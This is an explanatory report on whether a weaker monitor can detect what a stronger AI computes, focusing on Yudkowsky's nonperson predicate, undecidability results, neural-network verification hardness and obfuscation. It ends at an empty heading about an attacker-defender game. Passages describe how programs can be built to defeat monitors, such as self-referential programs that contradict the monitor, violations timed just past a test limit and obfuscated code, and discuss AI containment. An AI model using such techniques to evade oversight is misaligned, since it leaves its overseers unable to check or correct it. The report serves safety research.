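# Can a weaker monitor reliably tell what a stronger model is computing?

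## What the question asks

Computer programs often check other programs. A virus scanner inspects a file before anyone opens it, and a compiler looks for certain errors in code before anyone runs it. Checking is harder when the inspected program has more computing power, skill or knowledge than the inspector, and harder still when the question is how that program reaches its outputs. In this report, the weaker process is called the monitor and the stronger system the target. Logic, complexity theory, philosophy and experimental work on AI all bear on whether a monitor can reliably tell what a target is computing.

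In his December 2008 blog post *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a case where the answer could matter a great deal. Suppose an AI tries to predict human beings as accurately as it can. Astronomers trying to predict the planets began with cycles and epicycles, which bore little resemblance to the real solar system. They ended with models that followed a simplified Uranus moment by moment, so accurately that they could infer Neptune's existence from a remaining deviation in Uranus's orbit. An AI seeking similar accuracy might arrive at models of people so detailed that the models are themselves people, though not necessarily the same people they predict. A very good model of a human has to reproduce what humans say about their own consciousness, and it may produce those words for much the same reasons that a human does.

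A predictor also tests many hypotheses and drops the ones that fail. If the hypotheses are people, they "die when they are disproven", as Yudkowsky puts it, perhaps millions or trillions of them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this sort of harm "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, explains it as an AI containing morally relevant computations and treating them badly, for example by simulating humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroying them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, infer that regulators may one day need to monitor what happens entirely within an AI's private thought. Yudkowsky, who writes "mindcrime" as one word, does not treat cruelty as essential to it. His short wiki entry *Nonperson predicate* (2015) counts it as a potential catastrophe if an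 AI merely creates, runs and discards large numbers of such computations. In either case, the AI could behave well outwardly the whole time, so watching what it does in the world would not reveal the harm.

Yudkowsky asks how anyone knows that an AI clever enough to build such models will be clever enough not to, or that its models will contain too many abstractions to be conscious. A human mind may not be the simplest mind that can be conscious, and a part of a model labeled "abstract" is still a working part of a computation. This falls well short of showing that accurate models will be people, but it does show that nobody can rule it out, which is reason enough to want a test.

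### The nonperson predicate

In programming, a predicate is a function that returns one of two values. The nonperson predicate that Yudkowsky asked for returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for everything else. Yudkowsky's 2015 entry labels a 0 "Definitely not a person" and a 1 "Don't know", so the test never confirms that something is a person. The test has to come before the computation runs, because a monitor that starts the target and asks whether it is conscious may already have created a person.

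Such a test must never clear a person, and it must clear enough useful computations for engineers to build a capable AI out of them. The 2015 entry gives an example that meets only the first requirement: "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person". This test never clears a person, because no rock is a person. But it is useless, because it also fails to clear weather models, spreadsheets and chess engines.

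In terms borrowed from logic, a test is *sound* if it never clears a computation that has the unwanted property, and *complete* if it clears every computation that lacks it. The rocks test is sound but far from complete. A test that clears everything is complete, but it is unsound if even one computation has the property. A nonperson predicate must be sound, but instead of being complete it only has to clear "enough" computations, which is a vaguer requirement.

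Sound tests also combine well. If neither of two tests ever clears a person, then a computation that passes either one is safe. Yudkowsky could therefore hope for a toolbox in which a quick predicate clears the vast majority of models and more specific ones handle models of actual people. Nearly sound tests do not combine this way, because each added test introduces its own mistakes.

The design is lopsided because one kind of error is worse than the other. *The Interests of Digital Minds* illustrates this with a parable about two pest exterminators who have nailed a building shut. One hears what might be knocking from inside, or might be the wind. The other reasons that since they aren't certain, they may as well start fumigating. Answering "don't know" needlessly means losing a useful computation, while wrongly giving clearance may kill somebody.

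In theory, the predicate also needs only half a theory of consciousness, enough to tell when consciousness is absent. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help much in practice, because he suspected that confusion can't be half resolved, and he said he had no nontrivial example.

### Facts about a person, simulations of a person, and persons

"Contains a model of a person" can mean several things. A system may only store facts about Alice, such as that she takes the 8:15 train and hates coriander, which is no more worrying than a diary that records them. A simulation of Alice also steps through states that correspond to her perceiving, remembering and deciding, so it reaches its prediction by a process resembling the one in her head. Whether that simulation is a person is a separate question. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious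 whatever hardware it ran on. They reject the view of the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. If Searle is right, even a perfect simulation of Alice might not be a person.

A computation could also be a person without simulating anyone. For example, the most efficient way for an AI to manage its own memory might involve a component that reflects on itself and is conscious. A monitor that checked only for simulated humans would miss it.

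The monitor could look for the three conditions that Ward, in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes as necessary for personhood: agency, theory of mind (the capacity to attribute mental states to others) and self-awareness. A nonperson predicate could clear a computation by showing that any one of them is missing, but Ward finds the evidence on whether current language models meet them "surprisingly inconclusive". The choice of conditions is also open to dispute. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that, on John Rawls's political conception, an AI with no feelings at all could in principle be a person by having a sense of justice and a conception of the good. If so, a test that cleared every computation without sentience could wrongly clear a person.

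It is also debatable where a monitor should look. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about the characters that language models play, and locates their minds in the interaction between user and model, as each predicts the other. On that view, a monitor that inspects the model alone examines only part of such a mind.

### Programs, networks and what goes on inside them

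A program is a finite list of instructions. Alan Turing made this idea precise in 1936 with what we now call a Turing machine, which has a finite table of rules and an endless tape of symbols. At each step the machine reads one symbol, and the table determines what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and which rules apply next. A Turing machine is slow, but it can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. In the abstract, a monitor is a program that takes another program as input, which is possible because a program is itself a string of symbols.

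A real monitor has limited time, so theorists ask how the time needed grows with problem size. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the standard definitions. *Polynomial time* means that for a problem involving *n* objects, the time grows no faster than *n*ᵏ for some constant *k*. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. When *n* = 100, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

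The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody has a fast method for this, but given a list of 300 names, a checker needs only 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. Much of the hope for weak monitors depends on this gap between finding and checking. Most researchers believe the gap is real (in formal terms, that P and NP differ), though as of December 2026 nobody has proved it.

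A problem can be hard in theory without being hard in every case or taking exponential time to solve. Computational Complexity points out that P and NP could differ even if existing programs do well on the cases people care about. Theorists long supposed that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed *c* above zero, where *n* is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI disproved this in October 2026 with an algorithm that beats every such bound but is still slower than any polynomial-time algorithm.

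Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums on through many layers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs are good. The numbers the network computes between input and output are its *activations*. For instance, a unit with weights 1 and −0.5 that receives 4 and 2 computes 4 − 1 and passes on 3. Engineers with access to a network can record every activation exactly, but the activations have no labels showing what they represent.

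Some properties of a program depend only on its outputs, and others depend on how it computes them. For example, two programs might add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, one by keeping a running total (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on) and the other by calculating *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Given 100, both print 5050. This is a *behavioural property*, which any two programs with the same outputs for the same inputs must share. Holding the number 4950 at some point during the calculation is an *internal property*. The first program does this just before it adds 100, but the second never does.

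Suppose one program looks up Alice's recorded answers to a thousand questions in a table, while another simulates Alice answering them. Their answers to those questions are identical, even though only the second program simulates anybody. Being a person also seems to be an internal property, unless one thinks that behaving like a person in every respect is enough to be one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) acknowledges that, in practice, it is easier to tell which systems look like moral patients (beings whose interests count morally) than which systems are.

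### Weaker how, which targets, and how reliable?

A monitor can be weaker than its target in three ways. It can have less time or memory, as when a phone checks the work of a data centre. It can have less skill, just as a club chess player with an afternoon to think may still not see why a grandmaster's move is good. Or it can lack the right answer. A monitor with unlimited computing power and a perfect record of every activation is still weak in this third way if its builders cannot say what makes a computation a person.

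Yudkowsky's problem is mostly a lack of knowledge, and remedies for a lack of time do not obviously help with it. The list of 300 names works because everybody agrees on what a group of mutual friends is, but people do not agree on what a person is. Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano have disagreed over whether an AI could learn what people would count as a person without creating persons in the process.

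The question also depends on which programs are being monitored. Theorems in this area often concern arbitrary programs. The networks that companies train are a small fraction of these, and a monitor might do well on them while failing on strange programs that nobody will ever run. A program could also be built to hide the property, and Bostrom and Shulman expect cryptography to make some things easier to hide inside computers. The property may even end up hidden without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky's 2015 entry warns that the pressure to model humans accurately would tend to produce models that exploit loopholes in any test. If a test forbids simulations of people but allows simulations of gravity, the best remaining predictor might be a gravitational model whose moving bodies happen to encode a human.

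"Reliable" could mean always right, which requires a test that is both sound and complete. It could mean right whenever the monitor clears something, which requires only soundness. It could also mean right most of the time, but that standard is misleading when the property is rare. Suppose an AI runs a billion models, a thousand of which are persons. A monitor that clears every model is right 99.9999% of the time but misses all thousand persons. A much better monitor that catches 99% of the persons still misses ten. That catch rate would be excellent for a spam filter, but it may not be enough for Yudkowsky's purpose.

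Three choices with three options each make twenty-seven questions, and they do not all have the same answer. If the monitor must always be right about any program, the answer is no, at least for behavioural properties, and more computing power does not change that. If it only has to be right when it clears a program, the rocks test already qualifies, and the open question is how much more a test could clear. A guarantee of soundness for all programs also covers deceptive ones. If the standard is high accuracy on ordinary trained networks, the question is experimental, and someone has to build the monitor, find correct labels and measure its accuracy. A good score would be only weak evidence that the monitor works on a model that hides what it is computing.

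The competing answers partly reflect these choices. Computability theory rules out a test that correctly sorts every program by what it computes. According to complexity theory, a correct test exists for finite systems but may take too long to be practical. Specialists in program analysis reply that a cautious test, allowed to answer "don't know", can be enough. Another proposal requires the target to prove its answer, with the monitor checking the proof, or to argue for it against an equally strong opponent, with the monitor as judge. Some theorists hope that any structure responsible for a target's behavior has an explanation that a simple algorithm can check. Many experimenters do without guarantees and try to read the property directly from a trained network's activations, using a small classifier called a probe.

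## Why no test works for every program

No monitor can always be right about every program, however much computing power it has. Logicians proved this in the 1930s and 1950s. Their proofs apply even when the monitor is stronger than its target, because the limit comes from the range of programs it has to judge.

### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten will stop, while one that searches for an even number ending in 7 will run forever. The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

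The obvious way to find out whether a program stops is to run it and wait. This works if the program stops, but if it is still running after a billion steps, the observer can't tell from waiting alone whether it will stop later or run forever.

To see that no cleverer method works either, suppose somebody has written a perfect halting tester, H. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H always finishes and always answers correctly, with either "stops" or "runs for ever". Now make H a component of a new program, G. The input to G is the text of some program, and G does the following:

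1. G uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If H answers "stops", G enters an endless loop.
3. If H answers "runs for ever", G stops.

A program can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own source code. When G receives its own text, it loops forever if H outputs that G stops, and it stops if H outputs that G runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so an H that is always right cannot exist.

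If a program stops, running it for long enough will confirm that it does. But no procedure can identify every program that runs for ever without wrongly including some that stop. If one could, running it alongside the program being tested would always eventually give the right answer, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

### Rice's theorem

In a doctoral dissertation of 1951, Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same limit applies to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. (Logicians call a property *trivial* if every program has it or none does. Testing for a trivial property is easy, because the answer never changes.)

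Take the property of correctly adding up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and suppose that T is a perfect test for it. Somebody wants to know whether a program *p* stops on an input *x*. They write a new program, Q, which does two things when it receives a number *n*:

1. Q runs *p* on *x* and throws away the result.
2. Q then adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* and prints the total.

If *p* stops on *x*, Q always reaches the second step, so it is a correct but slow adding program. If *p* runs forever, Q never prints anything, so it isn't an adding program. We could therefore use T's verdict on Q to learn whether *p* stops on *x*, without running Q. This would work for every *p* and *x*, so T would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, and therefore T cannot exist.

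The same argument works for properties other than addition. The second step can use any program that has the property, as long as a program that never outputs anything lacks it. If the program with no output has the property, as with "never prints a credit card number", the argument applies to the opposite property instead, because a perfect test for one is also a perfect test for the other. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) extends the result from Turing machines to an idealised kind of network that feeds its activations back into itself and can run without limit.

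### From programs to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this construction to safety. Its program HaltHarm runs a program T on an input I and, if T stops, calls a routine that harms humans. A test that could identify every harmful program would therefore solve the halting problem. To extend this result to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program and that its input is the state of the world. It concludes that no computable strategy can always block such a machine when it would do harm and otherwise let it act.

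The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem rules out a procedure that works on every program, but engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes is predictable. In fact, a correct test exists for any single program. Either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" must be right about it, though we still have to find out which.

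Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets a specification, works for restricted programs such as train schedulers, but they doubt that a machine built to tackle epidemics and poverty could be restricted enough. CSER answers that a very capable AI need not run arbitrary subroutines and that its engineers could build it not to. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but that ability doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to calculate for reasons.

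I think there is no good rejoinder to this as a matter of logic.

The fact that a machine can run any program doesn't settle whether anyone can predict what it will do when running a particular one. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs", even though the paper argues that powerful AI cannot be contained.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also prove, in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary AI always gives acceptable outputs. But they stress that engineers need not start with an arbitrary AI. They can combine components with proven properties in ways that preserve those properties, which yields an infinite family of systems with guarantees. Melo, Máximo and colleagues also propose a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one.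 That would work for some purposes, but it would not help a simulated person, because the filter acts only after the computation has run.

Two papers from 2026 defend a broader impossibility. One of them, *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), argues that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and fast over an unlimited range of inputs. It bases this on Rice's theorem and, separately, on the point that a fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates the second point with two small classifiers, one that outputs 1 for every number above 0.04 and one that outputs 1 for every number above 0.06. If only thresholds up to 0.05 count as aligned, the first passes and the second fails, but a verifier that tries no input between 0.04 and 0.06 cannot tell them apart. This limits monitors that see only outputs, whereas a monitor that can read the stored thresholds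 can distinguish the classifiers without trying any inputs.

Agarwal also concedes that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they process a limited amount of text with limited numerical precision. The obstacle for these models is that checking a finite network can take too long.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code. Suppose that the effect of a rewrite depends only on what the program computes, and that some rewrites turn safe programs into unsafe ones. Under mild further conditions, keeping the same safety status after the next rewrite is then a non-trivial behavioural property of a program, so Rice's theorem rules out a general test for it. Adding a second AI as supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because any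 supervisor able to audit the first system in full would be just as hard to verify.

Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but that doesn't follow. A program that prints a number, and adds 1 to that number each time it rewrites itself, never stops changing its behaviour, yet it is easy to prove that it will always print a number. This inference also treats a result about self-modifying programs as a class as if it applied to each program individually.

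### What Rice's theorem leaves out

Rice's theorem covers only behavioural properties, so Alfonseca and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. A footnote in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the counterexample of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which we can determine by running it for seven steps.

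Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses this gap to criticize Alfonseca and colleagues. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it and then carry on with an ordinary calculation. Its outputs would match those of a machine that never wrote the secret, but anyone watching the tape could have read it. If containment includes keeping secrets off the tape, then containment is an internal property, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a test for it exists. Fox suspects the same is true of intelligence, because a chatbot that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent than a fast one that gave identical answers.

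The gap matters even more for Yudkowsky's problem, since modelling a person is also an internal property. Gumbau Mezquita defines safety by what a system does, not by its source code. Under that definition, a program that created and destroyed a million people before printing the correct weather forecast would count as safe.

A small change to the earlier proof shows that an internal property can still be undecidable. Let R be a program that runs *p* on *x* and then, if that finishes, simulates Alice for a day. R simulates a person if and only if *p* stops on *x*, so a perfect test for whether a program simulates a person would solve the halting problem.

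This version of the proof fails if *p* itself simulates a person. For example, *p* could be an endless simulation of Bob, and R would then simulate a person even though *p* never stops. The proof therefore also has to assume that the search in the first part of R never models a person. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar assumption, that running T cannot harm anybody, and defend it by saying that a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. That defense covers people outside the machine but not people inside it.

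The argument can be repaired by allowing only searches that plainly model no one. The first part of R can substitute whole numbers into a polynomial equation, one combination after another, and stop if it finds a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every such equation, whether a solution exists, so the argument still works with only these searches. It now has to assume only that substituting numbers into an equation never models a person.

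Most people would grant that the search alone does not create Bob. An endless search eventually tries numbers that encode a complete record of Bob's life, but anyone who thinks handling such a number is enough to create him would also have to say that a program that counts upwards for ever contains everybody. If the search alone does not create Bob, no test can be right about every program, even for the internal property that Yudkowsky cares about.

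Logicians have extended Rice's theorem to internal properties of programs. *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (2008) considers properties that two programs must share if they have the same behaviour and similar complexity, meaning roughly that their use of resources grows at a similar rate. It shows that any such property that a program can decide is trivial. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022) credit the idea to Andrea Asperti. Moyen and Simonsen (2019), in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, prove a more general result about classes of equivalent programs and apply it to the time and memory that programs use. In work before their 2022 paper, Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang generalised Rice's theorem to some other aspects of how programs compute, such as conditions that hold throughout a run.

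However, Asperti's theorem does not cover a property that distinguishes the table of Alice's answers from the simulation of her, because the two behave identically and both finish within some fixed time. For this property, we have to rely on the direct argument with the search.

### What a monitor can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, distinguishes confirming that a program breaks a rule from confirming that it keeps one, which Rice's theorem does not. In the paper's scenario, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but each verdict must rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. A set of programs is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually confirms every member and never confirms anything else.

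Suppose a program must never perform one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. A violation can be confirmed by running the program, and if it opens the safe at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is the certificate. Compliance cannot always be confirmed. For example, a program that runs *p* on *x* and opens the safe if *p* stops will keep the rule only if *p* runs forever, and no procedure can confirm that in every case.

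Other rules are harder to test because neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed. One requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. Even if the reports have matched so far, the next line may differ, and if one report is longer, the other run may just be slower. Another rule requires a program to answer every request eventually. No finite record can cover infinitely many requests or prove that a late answer will never come.

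Pérez-Acle proves that a category defined by visible behaviour can be confirmed only if a finite record of what a program does is enough to place the program in it permanently. "Calls the audit routine on input 0" meets this condition, because nothing the program does afterwards can undo the call. "Never opens the safe" doesn't meet it, because the program could still open the safe after the record ends.

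This is a problem for a nonperson predicate, which has to confirm in advance that a program will never model a person. No procedure can confirm that for every program, even if we generously assume that somebody could recognise a person in a finite record of a computation. Under that assumption, a monitor could confirm that a program does model a person by running it until one appeared, but by then the person would already exist.

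### A program that contains its own monitor

Pérez-Acle uses a program called *q* to show how much a sound monitor must miss when applying the rule about the safe. Given any sound rulebook for certifying safe programs and the procedure that checks its certificates, *q* uses that procedure to search for a certificate of its own safety, and opens the safe if it finds one. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own text.

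If the rulebook certified *q*, the search would succeed and *q* would open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook never does that, so the search never succeeds and *q* never opens the safe. This makes *q* a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify.

The program *q* consists of the checking procedure plus a fixed amount of extra code, so a rulebook whose checker is *n* bits long omits a safe program of about *n* bits. Adding *q* to the rulebook doesn't fix this, because the enlarged rulebook omits another safe program. Every sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs, because if it omitted only finitely many, adding them would make it complete. Pérez-Acle built *q* for four simple certifiers, 64 to 409 characters long. The extra code was under 950 characters, none of the certifiers approved its *q*, and no *q* opened the safe in 100,000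 steps.

The same trick works for persons. A program can search for a certificate that it models nobody, and simulate Alice if it finds one. As before, the search itself must not model anyone. Every sound nonperson predicate therefore fails to clear some harmless program. This limit is acceptable for Yudkowsky's purpose, because the predicate only has to clear enough useful computations, and this program isn't needed.

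Real programs run for a limited time, which makes the question decidable. Running a program in isolation for a million steps shows whether it opens the safe within that limit. Pérez-Acle shows that no monitor can always get the right answer sooner by reading the code. Suppose a program runs the monitor on its own text and then does the opposite of what the monitor predicts. It opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and stops without doing anything if the verdict is "forbidden". The verdict is therefore wrong whenever it arrives early enough for the program to act on it.

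A monitor that is always correct must therefore run for nearly the whole time limit on this program, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another. In a simulation with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, Pérez-Acle tested eight monitors against programs written to defeat them. The monitor that ran its target for the full limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran its target for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

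**Memory.** A monitor that is always right about programs with *m* bits of working memory must use more than about *m* bits, minus an amount that depends on the length of its code. If it needed much less, one of those programs could run the monitor and then behave in a way that makes its answer wrong. Melo and colleagues make the same point informally, arguing that checking every program on one computer takes a bigger computer, and checking the bigger one takes a bigger one still. Of the results here, this bears most directly on a weaker monitor, because a target with memory to spare can contain a complete working copy of its monitor.

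Randomness does not get around undecidability. Suppose a monitor flips coins and gives the right answer with probability at least two thirds on every program. A second monitor, without coins, could work through the possible coin flips, adding up the probability of each answer until one passed one half. That answer would always be correct, so the second monitor would be perfect, which undecidability rules out.

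### How rare the hard programs are

Each of these proofs needs only one program that the test gets wrong, and such programs may be uncommon. Pérez-Acle tested this on 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost at once. A test that checked the first 8 steps of each run missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. With 64 steps, it missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and with 128 or more it missed none.

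Those figures leave out programs that none of the paper's methods could classify, and any very late violation would most likely be among them. The figures are still consistent with a separate count of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, in which every unsafe program opened the safe by step 6. For the rule about secrets, running the test longer did not eliminate wrongful rejections. At every limit from 64 steps upwards, the test rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle traced the rejections at two of the longer limits to programs that publish the same endless report at two different speeds.

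So the halting problem is rarely a problem for somebody who picks programs at random, but it can be when somebody picks them deliberately. One of Pérez-Acle's templates counts down from a chosen number *d* and opens the safe at step 2*d* + 3. With *d* set to 63, the program opens the safe at step 129, just after a 128-step test has approved it. Long countdowns seldom arose by chance because the random programs could load only the numbers 0 to 7, but a programmer can write one in a minute without knowing much about the monitor. If the test is made longer, the programmer can choose a larger *d*.

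A subtler program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem. The test approved the program at every limit up to a million steps. The approval may well be correct, but running the program for a limited number of steps cannot establish that it is safe.

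A monitor that rarely errs on random programs can still have a 100% error rate against an opponent, who can submit only the programs it gets wrong, even if those are a billionth of the total. A training process can act as this opponent without any intent. If it keeps the models that predict best among those the monitor approves, it selects for models that the monitor wrongly approves whenever those mistakes allow better prediction. Yudkowsky's gravitational model with a human encoded in it could arise this way, however rare such models are among all possible models.

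## Why a finite system can still be too hard to classify

Real networks are finite, so a question like "does any input make this network output 1?" is decidable. A monitor could answer it by trying every input.

A network usually has too many possible inputs to try them all. One that reads black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. For many questions about networks, complexity theory also gives strong evidence that no method is fast in every case, including methods that avoid trying every input.

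Questions about a single input are much easier, because an engineer can run the network on that input and observe the result. But a nonperson predicate has to classify the target before the target runs.

### Writing a logic puzzle into a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, in *Reluplex* (2017). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether any input within given limits leads to an output within given limits is *NP-complete*, which means that the problem belongs to NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

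It belongs to NP because anyone who has found such an input can prove it by running the network once. To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, the paper translates 3-SAT into it. Suppose the puzzle is to choose true or false for A, B and C so that both of these clauses hold:

- A or B or not C
- not A or not B or C

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not *x*" as 1 − *x*. For each clause, it adds the three terms and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − sum), which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A final unit adds the results for all the clauses. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes this total equal the number of clauses, which is 2 here. Making A true and the others false gives 2, while making A and B true and C false gives 1 because the second clause fails.

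The network also has to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Otherwise, setting every variable to 0.5 would make each clause add up to 1.5 and pass. The paper's component for this, as printed, lets 0.5 through. A simple fix is to require *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) to equal 0, which is true only when *x* is 0 or 1.

The network grows in step with the puzzle, so a monitor that always answered such questions quickly would also solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, quickly. If P and NP differ, no such monitor exists. But since OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, the result suggests only that the monitor's running time must outgrow every polynomial, not that it must grow exponentially.

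A single bad input proves that a network can misbehave, but proving that no bad input exists may take much longer. Most complexity theorists believe that, for some safe networks, even the shortest proof of safety is too long to write down.

### Transformers and giant counters

Most language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a much stronger hardness result for one idealised class of transformers. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that deciding whether a given transformer in this class accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the problem.

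The proof relies on the fact that a small transformer can reject every text except very long ones. In one of the paper's examples, the transformer accepts only texts that count in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a letter after each number and a separator after each letter. It only needs to check that each number is one more than the one before and that neighbouring letters form a permitted pair. The shortest text that passes is 96 symbols long. With 40-digit numbers, the transformer would be only modestly larger, but the shortest passing text would contain about a trillion numbers.

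Bergsträßer and colleagues then stack such texts in rows and have the transformer compare each letter with the one in the same column of the row before. Each row can record one moment in the run of a Turing machine with an exponentially long tape, and the transformer accepts only a correct record of a successful run. Deciding whether the transformer accepts any text is therefore as hard as deciding whether the machine has a successful run. For some of these transformers, the shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, even though the size of the transformer is only polynomial in *n*. Deciding whether two such transformers always give the same answers is equally hard, so comparing a target with a trusted model would not avoid the difficulty.

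Unlike NP-completeness, this result rules out a polynomial-time test even if P equals NP, because some problems in EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

It depends on two idealisations. The first is that each attention unit takes information from only the highest-scoring position, whereas real transformers blend information from many. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends this simplification by noting that researchers often observe real transformers attending to very few positions. The second, which matters more here, is that inputs may have any length. If a model can read only a limited amount of text, a monitor can check any candidate input by running the model on it, and the problem is again in NP. That is still a serious obstacle. For a model that reads a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary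 of 100,000, the number of possible inputs has about five million digits.

### Finding the part responsible

Those results concern a network's outputs, but a monitor that looks for a model of a person has to examine the network's internals. To explain a network's behaviour, researchers often search for a *circuit*, a small set of neurons that produces the behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard many versions of this search are for networks made of simple layers that transformers also contain.

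One version of the problem is to find a circuit of at most a given size that, running alone, reproduces the network's output on one input. This is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but a network of 1,000 neurons has about 10⁸⁵ sets of 50 neurons. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is in a class that theorists believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means searching through all the inputs. Keeping the network shallow does not generally remove the difficulty. Neither does accepting a circuit of nearly the smallest size, under any of the five kinds of approximation the paper considers.

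Less ambitious searches can be fast. Polynomial-time algorithms can find all the neurons that are strongly active on every example in one list and weakly active on every example in another. They can also find a circuit that reproduces the output on one input, together with one neuron whose removal breaks it. One method switches off neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit is the set of neurons still on just before the change, and the last neuron switched off is the one whose removal breaks it. The circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons.

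Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods are solving this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits these methods find are often larger than necessary, and why circuits that match a network on the test inputs sometimes fail to match it on others. The second fault is worse for a monitor, because a circuit that matches the network only on the test inputs could omit the model of Alice entirely, while an oversized circuit that contains it may still reveal her.

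### Programs that hide how they work

NP-completeness shows that some cases are hard, but it gives no way to produce them. Cryptographers need to produce hard cases on demand, since a code that is only occasionally hard to break is useless. Their methods are therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a weak monitor can tell what a strong model is computing.

*Obfuscating* a program means rewriting it so that it behaves exactly as before but its code reveals less about how it works. The relevant kind here, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, guarantees that if two programs of equal size have the same behaviour, no polynomial-time procedure can tell their obfuscated versions apart with a probability noticeably better than one half. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed an efficient obfuscator of this kind, whose security rests on well-studied assumptions about which problems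 are hard.

Somebody could take the table of Alice's recorded answers and the simulation of Alice that gives the same answers, pad the smaller program until the two are the same size, and then obfuscate both. No efficient monitor could tell which was which, even with access to all the code. Whether the obfuscated simulation still simulates Alice is a separate question, as it is for a simulation that runs under encryption.

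### A game between an attacker and a defender

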